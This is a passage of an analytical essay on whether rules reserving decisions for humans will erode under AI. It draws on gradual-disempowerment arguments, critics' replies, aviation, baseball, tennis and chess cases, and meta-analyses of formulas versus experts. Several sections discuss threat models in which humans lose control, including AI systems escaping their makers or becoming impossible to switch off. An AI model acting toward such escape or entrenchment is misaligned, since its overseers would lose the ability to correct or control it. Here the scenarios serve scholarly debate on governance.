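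*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study about who should receive donated kidneys, provides better evidence. Many participants recognized that human moral judgment is flawed and hoped that AI could reduce the flaws, but still wanted human experts to make the final decision. The study attributes this view to most participants, though it cites only six who held it. Similarly, in the experiments that Lobel mentions, patients would accept worse care to have a human decide.

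Huq's suggestion that the wish for a human is a passing habit has had one early test. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) ran the same survey in Switzerland in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with about 1,500 people each time. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. So greater familiarity did not make people more comfortable with AI, at least at first. But seventeen months is too short to show what the next generation will think, and even in 2023 only a minority wanted to keep AI out entirely.

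### Which grounds survive

The reasons for keeping a decision human differ in how strongly they would still apply if the machine never made mistakes, and in whether they require a human to decide every case.

| Ground | If the machine never errs | Must a human decide each case? |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgment, including catching the machine's errors | Defeated | No |
| Answerability | Weakened, because there are no wrong predictions to answer for | No, if an official answers for the machine |
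| Public preference | Weakened, to the extent that people want a human because they expect better decisions | Only if people still want this once they know how accurate the machine is |
| Role reversibility | Untouched, if self-rule matters for its own sake | Yes |
| Dignity | Untouched, at least for killing | Yes, for killing |
| Democratic authority | Mostly untouched | No, but humans must choose the aims and perhaps handle exceptions |
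| Dependence on people | Untouched, and possibly strengthened | In enough cases that people could refuse to cooperate |

A reason for keeping a decision human can still be outweighed, even if it doesn't depend on who decides more accurately. If the parole machine were only slightly better than the board, releasing 55 dangerous prisoners instead of 60 and keeping 130 harmless ones in prison instead of 140, someone who valued role reversibility might reasonably keep the board. If the machine were perfect, the same person could justify keeping the board only by valuing role reversibility more than preventing at least 60 violent crimes and freeing 140 people every year.

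## The view that reserved decisions will wear away

The view that reserved decisions will wear away is a forecast, and it could be right even if every reservation rule deserved to last. The best-known argument for it concerns society as a whole rather than particular rules. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People influence all three explicitly, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because all three have needed people to run them. If machines do that work instead, the implicit influence weakens, and the paper predicts that the explicit means will weaken too.

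They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people hear, while changes in culture affect how people vote and spend. At some point, they expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. Their argument does not require any AI system to disobey its instructions. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defended it in an interview recorded in August 2025.

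### The argument applied to one rule

For a single reservation rule, such as California's requirement that a physician decide on medical necessity, the argument needs roughly seven premises:

1. Organisations have left the decision to humans partly because nothing else could make it. (Empirical, about the past.)
2. Machines can make the decision well enough, and cheaply enough, that organisations no longer need human judgment for it. (Empirical.)
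3. Organisations that keep using human judgment lose money, customers or wars to those that don't. (Empirical.)
4. The winners use their influence to weaken the rule, and the public gets used to machine decisions. (Empirical.)
5. Voters, courts, professions and owners don't resist strongly enough to stop this. (Empirical.)
6. Each step is hard to reverse, for instance because the people who could do the job have left or lost the skill. (Empirical.)
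7. A decision that a human only signs is no longer human in the sense that matters. (A value judgment about which kinds of influence count.)

The second premise doesn't require the machine to outperform anyone. Cigna's PxDx list, for example, saved a lot of labour whether or not it was accurate. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor could sign 3,000 denials an hour, compared with six if each file took ten minutes.

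The third premise probably applies earlier than it seems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. A careful insurer would therefore lose business to a rival whose physicians approve the software's drafts before it lost any to a rival with no physicians. Both insurers would have a physician's name on every denial, so the law would protect the careful one only if regulators could tell the two practices apart. In air defence the pressure comes from reaction time, and in financial markets it shows up as lost market share.

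*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how the third and sixth premises could work together. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. Later, essential services depend on the automation and people have lost the skills to take over again, so switching it off would be as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. This account is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the later steps will happen.

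The seventh premise matters because people can hand over a decision without losing control of it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Permanent disempowerment would also require them to lose any realistic way to regain their influence. If California let software deny claims but could easily restore the physicians a year later, a reserved decision would have ended without making Californians much less powerful. Reservation rules could therefore wear away as forecast without humanity being permanently disempowered.

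### Three ways for a rule to fail

A reservation rule can fail by repeal, by flight or by hollowing out. The first two examples below are hypothetical.

- Repeal: California deletes the sentence that forbids software to deny care.
- Flight: California requires a human operator in self-driving trucks, and freight companies send driverless trucks through Nevada instead.
- Hollowing out: company doctors sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files, as former Cigna employees described.

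Only repeal removes the rule itself. Flight leaves it in force, but it covers fewer and fewer of the decisions people wanted it to cover. With hollowing out, the law stays in place and a person still signs, but that person no longer really makes the decision.

Repeal is the easiest to see and probably the easiest to fight, because legislators have to vote for it in public. Flight works only for activities that can move. A freight company can change its route, but a prisoner in Pennsylvania can't apply for parole in Ohio. Hollowing out requires neither a vote nor a move, since an insurer can bring it about by giving its physicians more cases and less time for each, perhaps without anyone deciding that they should stop using their judgment. This seems the most likely route for many rules, and entrenchment does little to block it, because people can still approve decisions without reading the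 file when the law is hard to repeal.

### Whether owners and voters would stay in control

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* have mostly attacked its conclusion about humanity. On the forum LessWrong, one critic accepted that society may serve people partly because it needs their labour, but expected power to end up with a few humans, or with AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. Companies mostly serve their shareholders today, and the critic couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why politicians couldn't win elections by campaigning against a system that left everyone worse off. The critic asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and no human ended up in charge.

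One of the paper's authors replied that control is already looser than this suggests. He said he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and he thought many chief executives didn't understand most of what happened in theirs. An executive who noticed the company doing something harmful could close a department, but that wouldn't stop the harm if competitors were all doing the same thing. He also thought politicians' incentives already lead them to tolerate some systems with bad results. These are fair points about how weak control can be, but they don't provide the story the critic asked for.

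Even if the objection is right about owners, it matters little for reservation rules. Suppose an insurer's shareholders fully control what its software does. They may still want the physicians to sign quickly, because careful review costs money, and their control is then one of the reasons that humans stop making the decision.

Voters are different, because they may be patients themselves and most gain little from cheaper denials. The laws in California, Arizona and Utah show that legislators will sometimes act for them. But voters can object only to what they notice, and a decision that a person approved with little thought looks much like a careful one from outside.

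A different criticism concerns the paper's first premise. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions serve people well enough today for it to hold, and whether society can still recognise and correct problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that existing systems are often terrible at giving people what they want. He thinks they get by because there is a large surplus to waste, and that the argument for disempowerment doesn't need every one of the paper's claims.

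Decades before modern AI, Pennsylvania's parole board almost always followed its interviewer's recommendation. If the members merely approved what they received, replacing the interviewer with a machine would take no judgment away from the board. Measuring how much reserved decisions have eroded therefore requires knowing how much humans decided beforehand, which in some cases may have been very little.

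### Whether AI would help people keep control

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what its user or designer intends. Several critics in the LessWrong discussion argue that aligned AI would make gradual disempowerment unlikely, because people could ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would leave them powerless and refuse it if so. In the comments on Mowshowitz's essay, one of the paper's authors acknowledges a related point from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and others that AI systems serving particular people or organisations would at some stage start working on the problem for them. Another commenter compares a suitably obedient AI to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, rather than a sedan chair, in which others do the walking, but admits that nobody yet has a technical plan for building such an AI.

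The author replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. His example was several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might use their skill to make binding threats before the others could. He said he wasn't certain, and that his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

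Another exchange in the LessWrong debate was about whether keeping humans in charge puts a team at a competitive disadvantage. A defender of the forecast imagined two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected A to win, and A's humans to lose power despite the win. A critic answered that B's AI could compete just as hard as A's and let the humans decide later how to use what it gained, so B would give up almost nothing.

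The critic accepted that B would lose ground if it first had to spend a month making its AI safe. In the critic's example, B is equally likely to finish at any point from three months behind A to three months ahead. Without the delay, B finishes first half the time. With the delay, B wins only if it would otherwise have finished more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work also has only a 50% chance of succeeding, B's chance of winning with a safe AI is one in six, which is a serious loss but one that B suffers only once.

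This reply doesn't apply well to reservation rules. A physician takes as long over the thousandth claim as over the first, so the extra time that human judgment takes never goes away. Team B also avoids spending that time by letting its AI make the decisions along the way, while the humans control only what happens to the proceeds. People could keep that kind of control and still give up most reserved decisions, so the critic's optimism about human power is compatible with the forecast that these decisions will wear away.

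But a reservation rule is a way to solve a collective action problem. If every insurer in California has to pay for careful review, none of them loses business to a local rival by doing it. So the third premise is weakest where a rule binds all competitors and someone enforces it.

### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the fifth premise. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out the social mechanisms that would decide whether they come true. The forecasts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and they treat the public as onlookers. They also assume that AI will spread similarly everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

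Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects stronger resistance in future, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

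The old examples give only limited support, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Modern reservation rules are better evidence. Legislators passed the health insurance laws in response to software already in use, which is the kind of feedback he finds missing. Public opinion can move the same way, as it did in Switzerland after ChatGPT's release. However, a law passed in anger can still lose its effect once people stop paying attention.

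Defenders have two answers to this kind of objection, though neither replies directly to Jedlička. He says the paper assumes that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could hold off a revolution. Mowshowitz thinks that stopping people from using AI would require even more coordination than pausing its development, because every firm and country gains by using the better tool. His argument is persuasive about a worldwide ban on machine decisions but less so about a single rule, because a state can leave parole decisions to its parole board without any other state's agreement.

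Jedlička doesn't rule out the forecast. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the forecast for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. His criticism is a reason to be less confident and to expect different results in different countries. He doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed. Slow adoption could delay the process either way.

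### What would count against the forecast

The fact that a rule reserving decisions for humans is still law is weak evidence against the forecast, which allows for rules that remain in force but no longer matter. It is also weak evidence where machines are still worse or more expensive than people, because there is not yet any pressure to drop the rule.

A better test would measure what the humans contribute over time. Suppose a regulator adds 200 invented claims a year to the cases an insurer's physicians review, each with a wrong recommendation from the software, and the physicians catch 150 of them in the first year. Over the next ten years, the software becomes cheaper and more accurate than the physicians, and insurers in other states stop using physicians. If the Californian physicians still catch about 150 a year, the decision has stayed human in substance despite the conditions that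 were forecast to wear it away. If they catch only 20, the result supports the forecast.

One result like the first could be an exception, but several in different fields would be strong evidence that the third, fifth or sixth premise is wrong. Ten years is a fair deadline for those who expect the change to come quickly, such as Mowshowitz, who says that "gradual" here doesn't mean very many years. Without a deadline, a defender of the view could always answer that the erosion hasn't started yet.

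Cases where a decision went back from machines to people would count against the sixth premise in particular. Flint returned to human judgment about its water pipes, but it did so while people who could do the work were still available. Stronger evidence would be a hospital or an army that successfully returned a decision to people after relying on machines for a generation.

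## The view that institutions can keep decisions human, and the cases behind it

The opposing forecast is that rules reserving decisions for humans can last, because AI needs more than ability before it can take over a decision. Somebody has to turn it into a product, a regulator may have to approve it, organisations have to change how they work, and professions may resist. Even a program that judged medical necessity perfectly would have no authority to deny a claim in California until the legislature changed the law.

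The best-known version of this argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. They expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm.

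Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. They compiled about 50 uses of such software and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to anticipate how a complex model will behave in use. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. In training, the tool had relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict sepsis before a physician suspects it.

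This is better evidence that new AI spreads slowly than that decisions stay human. The organisations on the list avoided complex models but were already using formulas. Cigna's PxDx wasn't complex either, yet it let doctors sign denials in batches. Hospitals also used the sepsis tool despite its flaw.

### Ability and authority

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They make the same argument in reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rival forecast AI 2027 and thinks much depends on whether AI starts to improve itself.

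Narayanan and Kapoor's answer seems right about formal authority. But as a program improved, an insurer's physicians could defer to it more and more without needing a regulator's approval. They also describe their position as a prescription as much as a prediction. They think limits on AI should lie outside the system, but institutions may not keep them there.

Someone who wants humans to keep a decision might welcome slow institutions, but these can preserve bad arrangements as well as good ones. The newsletter's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

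The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in the newsletter that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Similarly, reservation rules can restrain an airline that needs a licence, but they do much less to restrain someone who doesn't need anyone's permission.

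In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asks how much the view leaves for people to do. The critic reads Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions that Apple's Tim Cook makes now. The original essay does predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. But people who control AI don't necessarily make the reserved decisions themselves. For example, a physician who audits an insurer's software once a month is controlling AI, even though the software decides which claims to deny.

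### Two pilots in the cockpit

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Only the captain and co-pilot remain. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other commercial plane with more than nine passenger seats.

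The two-pilot rule requires two humans in the cockpit, but it doesn't reserve a particular decision for them and has never required them to do everything themselves. The autopilot can do much of the flying, though pilots lose some manual skill as a result, and the rule on vertical separation that Lobel cites even requires it to.

Airbus and Dassault approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 about flying with fewer pilots. Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific worked on a plan to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025. By 2023 EASA had ruled out single-pilot airliners before 2030, but it was considering solo flying during cruise, the less demanding middle part of a flight, from as early as 2027. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* explains that the idea was attractive because one pilot could rest on a long flight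 without the airline having to carry a replacement. Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reports that Air France's chief executive said the idea was not a priority and that pilots' unions opposed it.

By then EASA had already commissioned a study of whether solo cruising could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They considered solo periods of up to two and a half hours and found several problems:

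- Illness: in an earlier simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The sensors that the researchers examined were less accurate than a colleague, who can see someone sweating and ask what is wrong.
- Waking up: a pilot's thinking may be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep, so help would not be available immediately.
- Checking: in one simulator scenario the solo pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.
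- Toilet breaks: healthy pilots need one about every two hours, but a solo pilot would have to stay strapped in.

The diversion shows that a second person's judgment can change the outcome, at least in a simulator, so the two-pilot rule has survived in substance as well as in law and form. But the automation was not better than a co-pilot at the whole task, because it could hold a course but couldn't do everything a co-pilot does.

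Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that solo cruising was equally safe, not that it was more dangerous. Their simulator crews performed no worse after an interrupted rest, though few people took part, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to help. If opponents had been required to prove that solo cruising was less safe, it might have gone ahead on the same evidence.

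EASA accepted the result and will now concentrate on testing new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for years. Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit for airlines unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and airlines would have had to pay for new equipment and training.

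US regulators have restored a two-pilot requirement after decades of exceptions. From 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. It ended this policy in September 2026 with its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). A review had found falsified records and improper training, and the FAA had withdrawn or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. The FAA also found that, among Citations flown solo, these jets had about twice the accident rate of the others.

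*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two aviation groups have asked the FAA to release its data. The request is reasonable, because the FAA calculated accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown, and it compared solo flights in different models with each other rather than with two-pilot flights. The figure therefore doesn't show how much a second pilot helps. Still, the case shows that a regulator can bring back a human role after 42 years. This was probably easier because other operators had kept flying with two pilots throughout, so the skill had not disappeared.

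### Ball and strike calls

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether it was a strike, meaning that it passed through a defined zone over the plate, or a ball. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players appeal these calls to a machine that tracks pitches with cameras. According to ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

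Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* counted 4,452 challenges by about mid-June, of which 53.3% succeeded. Catchers were right 59.4% of the time and batters 47.4%. Players challenge only the calls they think are mistaken, so the success rate is not the share of all calls that umpires get wrong. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that three weeks into the season, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls and succeeded 54% of the time. So the machine had reversed about 1.4% of all calls, or roughly two a game. Umpires' real error rate is probably higher, since teams have few challenges and won't notice every mistake.

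The machine is better at this task almost by definition, because the league treats its measurement as the right answer. The machine doesn't do the rest of an umpire's job, such as judging whether a runner reached a base in time. No team could defect by bringing its own machine, and the league could have refused to use one. The league chose to leave the first decision with the umpire, who still settles the roughly 97% of calls that nobody challenges.

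An umpire who has to call a pitch before seeing the machine's answer can't just copy it. In insurance, the software usually makes its recommendation first and a physician then signs it. An insurer could instead have physicians record their own decision before they see the recommendation, though this would save them less time.

### Tennis lines

Judging by tennis, a challenge system may be only a stage toward full automation. Major tournaments began letting players challenge line calls electronically in 2006. Over the next two decades most of them replaced their line judges altogether, including Wimbledon in 2025. The French Open still had line judges that year.

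A line judge's main job is to decide whether a ball landed in or out, so once a machine did this better, the judge had little else to do. At tournaments that switched, the line judge's role did not survive in any of the three senses, although a chair umpire still oversees the match. Players could not defect, and the tournaments could have kept the judges but preferred the machine. The power to block a change doesn't preserve a human role if the people who have that power want the change.

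Baseball might follow the same path. Each successful challenge shows players and spectators that the umpire was wrong, and they may eventually ask why the machine doesn't make every call. They may also enjoy the challenges and want to keep them, and one season is too short to tell which will happen.

### Chess

Chess is the clearest example of people continuing to make decisions that machines make far better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and AlphaZero later taught itself in a few hours to play better than any human. Winning is the whole task, so the machine is better at all of it. But people still compete with each other, and because the rules forbid them to consult a computer during a game, they make the decisions in practice as well as officially.

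Chess players have a strong incentive to cheat, because secret help from a computer could make an average player unbeatable. Organisers therefore have to guard against cheating, but they have no reason to drop the ban on computer help, because they are selling chess played by people.

This is also why chess is a poor guide to most reserved decisions. A physician's mistake can leave a patient without treatment, while a grandmaster's bad move has no such effect. The argument for giving decisions to the better decider assumed that decisions exist to serve the people they affect. Chess serves players and spectators partly because humans make the moves, but patients usually want a physician's review because they want the right treatment. Jury trials may be closer to chess, if Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right that citizens judging one another is valuable in itself.

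### Human decisions for those who can pay

Human decisions might also survive without any reservation rule, because some people will pay for them or have the influence to get them. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean an unearned ability to avoid AI and get personal treatment from a human. In one example, predictive software flags poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek publicly funded mental health care. The software never screens families who pay a private therapist to treat the same conditions. Similarly, wealthy litigants hire lawyers while others rely on legal software, and prominent social media users avoid the crude automated moderation that everyone else gets.

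The privilege is being able to choose, which doesn't always mean choosing a human. Automated border checks, for example, began as a perk for elite frequent fliers, who were glad to skip the queue. Lévesque is mainly concerned with people opting out of systems that are inaccurate or that exist to police them.

Someone with a weak case might pay to avoid a more accurate machine because they want a lenient decision rather than an accurate one. A person who had probably committed benefit fraud, for example, would have a better chance with a sympathetic official than with perfect software. More accurate machines could therefore make human treatment less attractive to honest people and more attractive to those with something to hide.

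If human decisions survived only in this way, most people would lose them. Bad software could also become harder to fix, because the people with the most political influence would have the least experience of it. California's rule avoids this problem because it covers every patient. Some data-protection laws instead give people a right to ask for human review, which mostly helps those who know how to use it.

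### What the surviving cases share

The table compares the four cases with California's rule for insurers.

| Case | Is the machine better at the whole task? | Who could defect? | Who can block the change? | Does the human role survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cockpits | Not shown | Airlines, but a missing pilot is easy to spot | Aviation regulators | In law, form and substance |
| Ball and strike calls | Yes, by the league's measure | No team | The league | Yes, except on challenged calls |
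| Tennis line calls | Yes, by the tournaments' measure | No player | Tournament organisers | Not where tournaments have switched |
| Chess | Yes | Players who cheat | Organisers | In law, form and substance |
| California insurance denials | Unknown | Insurers that rush their physicians | The legislature | In law; substance is hard to check |

Where the human role has survived, one body sets the rules for all the competitors, so nobody loses much by obeying them. It is also fairly easy to see whether the human is doing the job. An inspector can count pilots, and a stadium can watch an umpire make a call, but it is much harder to tell whether a physician thought about a file before signing. Even an easy check helps only if someone does it, and the FAA's exemptions had existed for about 40 years before the review that uncovered the widespread violations.

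Tennis also had a single rule-maker and highly visible judges, so these conditions are not enough to keep decisions human. The rule-maker also needs a reason to keep the human. EASA keeps two pilots because nobody has shown that one is as safe, and chess organisers keep human players because they want to see people play.

Four cases can't show how often reservation rules last, especially when they were chosen because they are well known. Other human roles, such as the navigator and the radio operator, have disappeared. The cases also leave out the hardest situation, where the machine is better, mistakes cause serious harm and competitors profit from using less human judgment. A mistake in chess or baseball can lose someone a game. Mistakes in a cockpit can kill hundreds of people, but the machine has not been shown to be better there.

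EASA says that a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert, might eventually allow new ways of operating if flights with two pilots show that it improves safety. EASA would then have to decide whether it wanted a second pilot for any reason other than safety.

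## How often machines decide better than experts

In 1954, Paul Meehl asked whether a formula or an expert predicts better when both have the same information and the question has only a few possible answers. Typical questions are whether a prisoner will break parole and whether an applicant will pass a course. Meehl found that formulas predict at least as well as experts, and researchers have been testing this finding ever since.

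Meehl's question was narrower than people often assume, because he asked only about predictions. A formula could predict who would do well at a law school, but it couldn't determine whom the school should admit. According to Recht, Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. He also allowed that a clinician might have to watch a patient's face and record what they saw before a formula could use the information.

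### A parole score from 1928

The earliest study Meehl found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, including a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

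Burgess then compared his score with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists, using data on 1,000 men. The psychiatrists could call a man likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten points and failure for everyone else. Recht gives these results:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
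|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score beat psychiatrist A by only one point on successes and tied with psychiatrist B on violations, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could avoid hard cases by calling them uncertain. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe the result a little differently, with the psychiatrists slightly ahead on successes and far behind on violations.

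Burgess hoped that his score would make parole fairer, less political and more generous. But its predictions of failure were right only about half the time, so if the board had refused parole to every man with a low score, about half of those men would have kept to their parole if released.

### What later comparisons found

Many researchers have since repeated the contest in other fields. In a 1976 study that Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers used financial information on 60 firms to try to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a formula.

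That gap is close to the average. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 comparisons from research on human health and behaviour, and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Recht puts the experts' figure at less than 6%, which is at or just below the bottom of the paper's range. The advantage for formulas held across tasks, kinds of expert and levels of experience. Experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview.

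By Recht's count, formulas and experts were within about five percentage points in 48% of the comparisons. The evidence that formulas are rarely worse than experts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are usually far better. Where the two perform equally well, the case for lifting a rule that reserves the decision for humans has to rest on cost, speed or consistency.

A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found much the same in research on mental health and counselling. It covered 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than experts. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, experts did better in 10%, and the rest were about even. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the two reviews probably share many studies.

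Employers and universities make similar predictions about applicants. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to the expert and the formula as closely as they could, and never let the formula use anything the expert lacked. They then correlated each set of predictions with what happened later.

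| What they predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer that hires three in ten applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the information in their heads.

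A formula can look better than it is if researchers test it on the same people they fit it to, because it picks up coincidences that won't recur. After the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not do better than the formula on either. Before any correction, the formula was ahead in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

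### Why averages favour the formula

Recht's argument that scoring by averages favours the formula rests on a short proof, which starts by sorting people into groups with identical records. Let x be a record, nₓ the number of people who have it, and qₓ the share of those people who go on to reoffend. Let p(x) be the prediction for everyone with that record, and let S be the scoring function, with 1 standing for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who doesn't. The average score for all N people is then

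S_avg = Σₓ (nₓ/N) × [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)]

The only information about the people in each bracket is qₓ, the rate at which they reoffend, so the best prediction for a record depends only on that rate, whatever scoring function the researchers choose. The details of a prisoner's life can affect the prediction only if they are in the record.

A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, so that lower scores are better. The bracket becomes

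q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the other term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. So if 20% of the people with a certain record reoffend, the best prediction for each of them is 20%.

Suppose the records of 100 prisoners show only whether they have earlier convictions. Of the 60 without any, 12 reoffend, and of the 40 with some, 24 do. The formula predicts a 20% chance of reoffending for everyone in the first group and 60% for everyone in the second. A psychiatrist starts from the same rates but adds ten percentage points for half of the men in each group and subtracts ten for the other half.

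| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Formula | 0.192 |
| Psychiatrist, if her distinctions have nothing to do with who reoffends | 0.202 |
| Psychiatrist, if the men reoffend at exactly the rates she gives | 0.182 |

In the last row, she has noticed something real that isn't in the records. If someone added it, the records would show four groups instead of two, and a formula that used the right rate for each group would match her score.

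In practice, researchers have to estimate the rates from earlier cases, so a formula can lose to an expert if it rests on too few cases, uses the wrong facts or is applied to a population that has changed. When the future resembles the past, though, Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" in the formula's favor.

### Why experts do worse than they could

The proof doesn't explain why experts often do so much worse than the formula, since they could in principle estimate the same rates and do equally well.

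Experts seem to do worse than machines largely because they are inconsistent. A hiring manager might give a lot of weight to test scores for one applicant and to a confident interview for the next. Researchers can measure the effect of this inconsistency by fitting an equation to an expert's past judgments and then using the equation in the expert's place. The equation contains only the knowledge that the expert's judgments revealed, but it weighs the facts the same way every time. Kuncel and colleagues report that such equations consistently outperform the experts they are based on.

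An expert's departures from her usual weights could also reflect insight. If so, the part of her judgment that the equation fails to reproduce should help predict outcomes. Researchers have tested this and usually found that this part has little or no predictive value.

Experts are better at gathering information than at combining it. In a 1972 study that Dawes and colleagues recount, pathologists examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. They rated each sample on nine features and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had picked up information relevant to survival but did not combine it well in their overall ratings.

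This finding suggests dividing the work so that people make the observations and a formula combines them. Whether that would satisfy a reservation rule depends on what the rule reserves. If parole board members rated each prisoner's remorse and left the rest to a formula, they would still influence the outcome but would no longer make the decision.

### The broken leg

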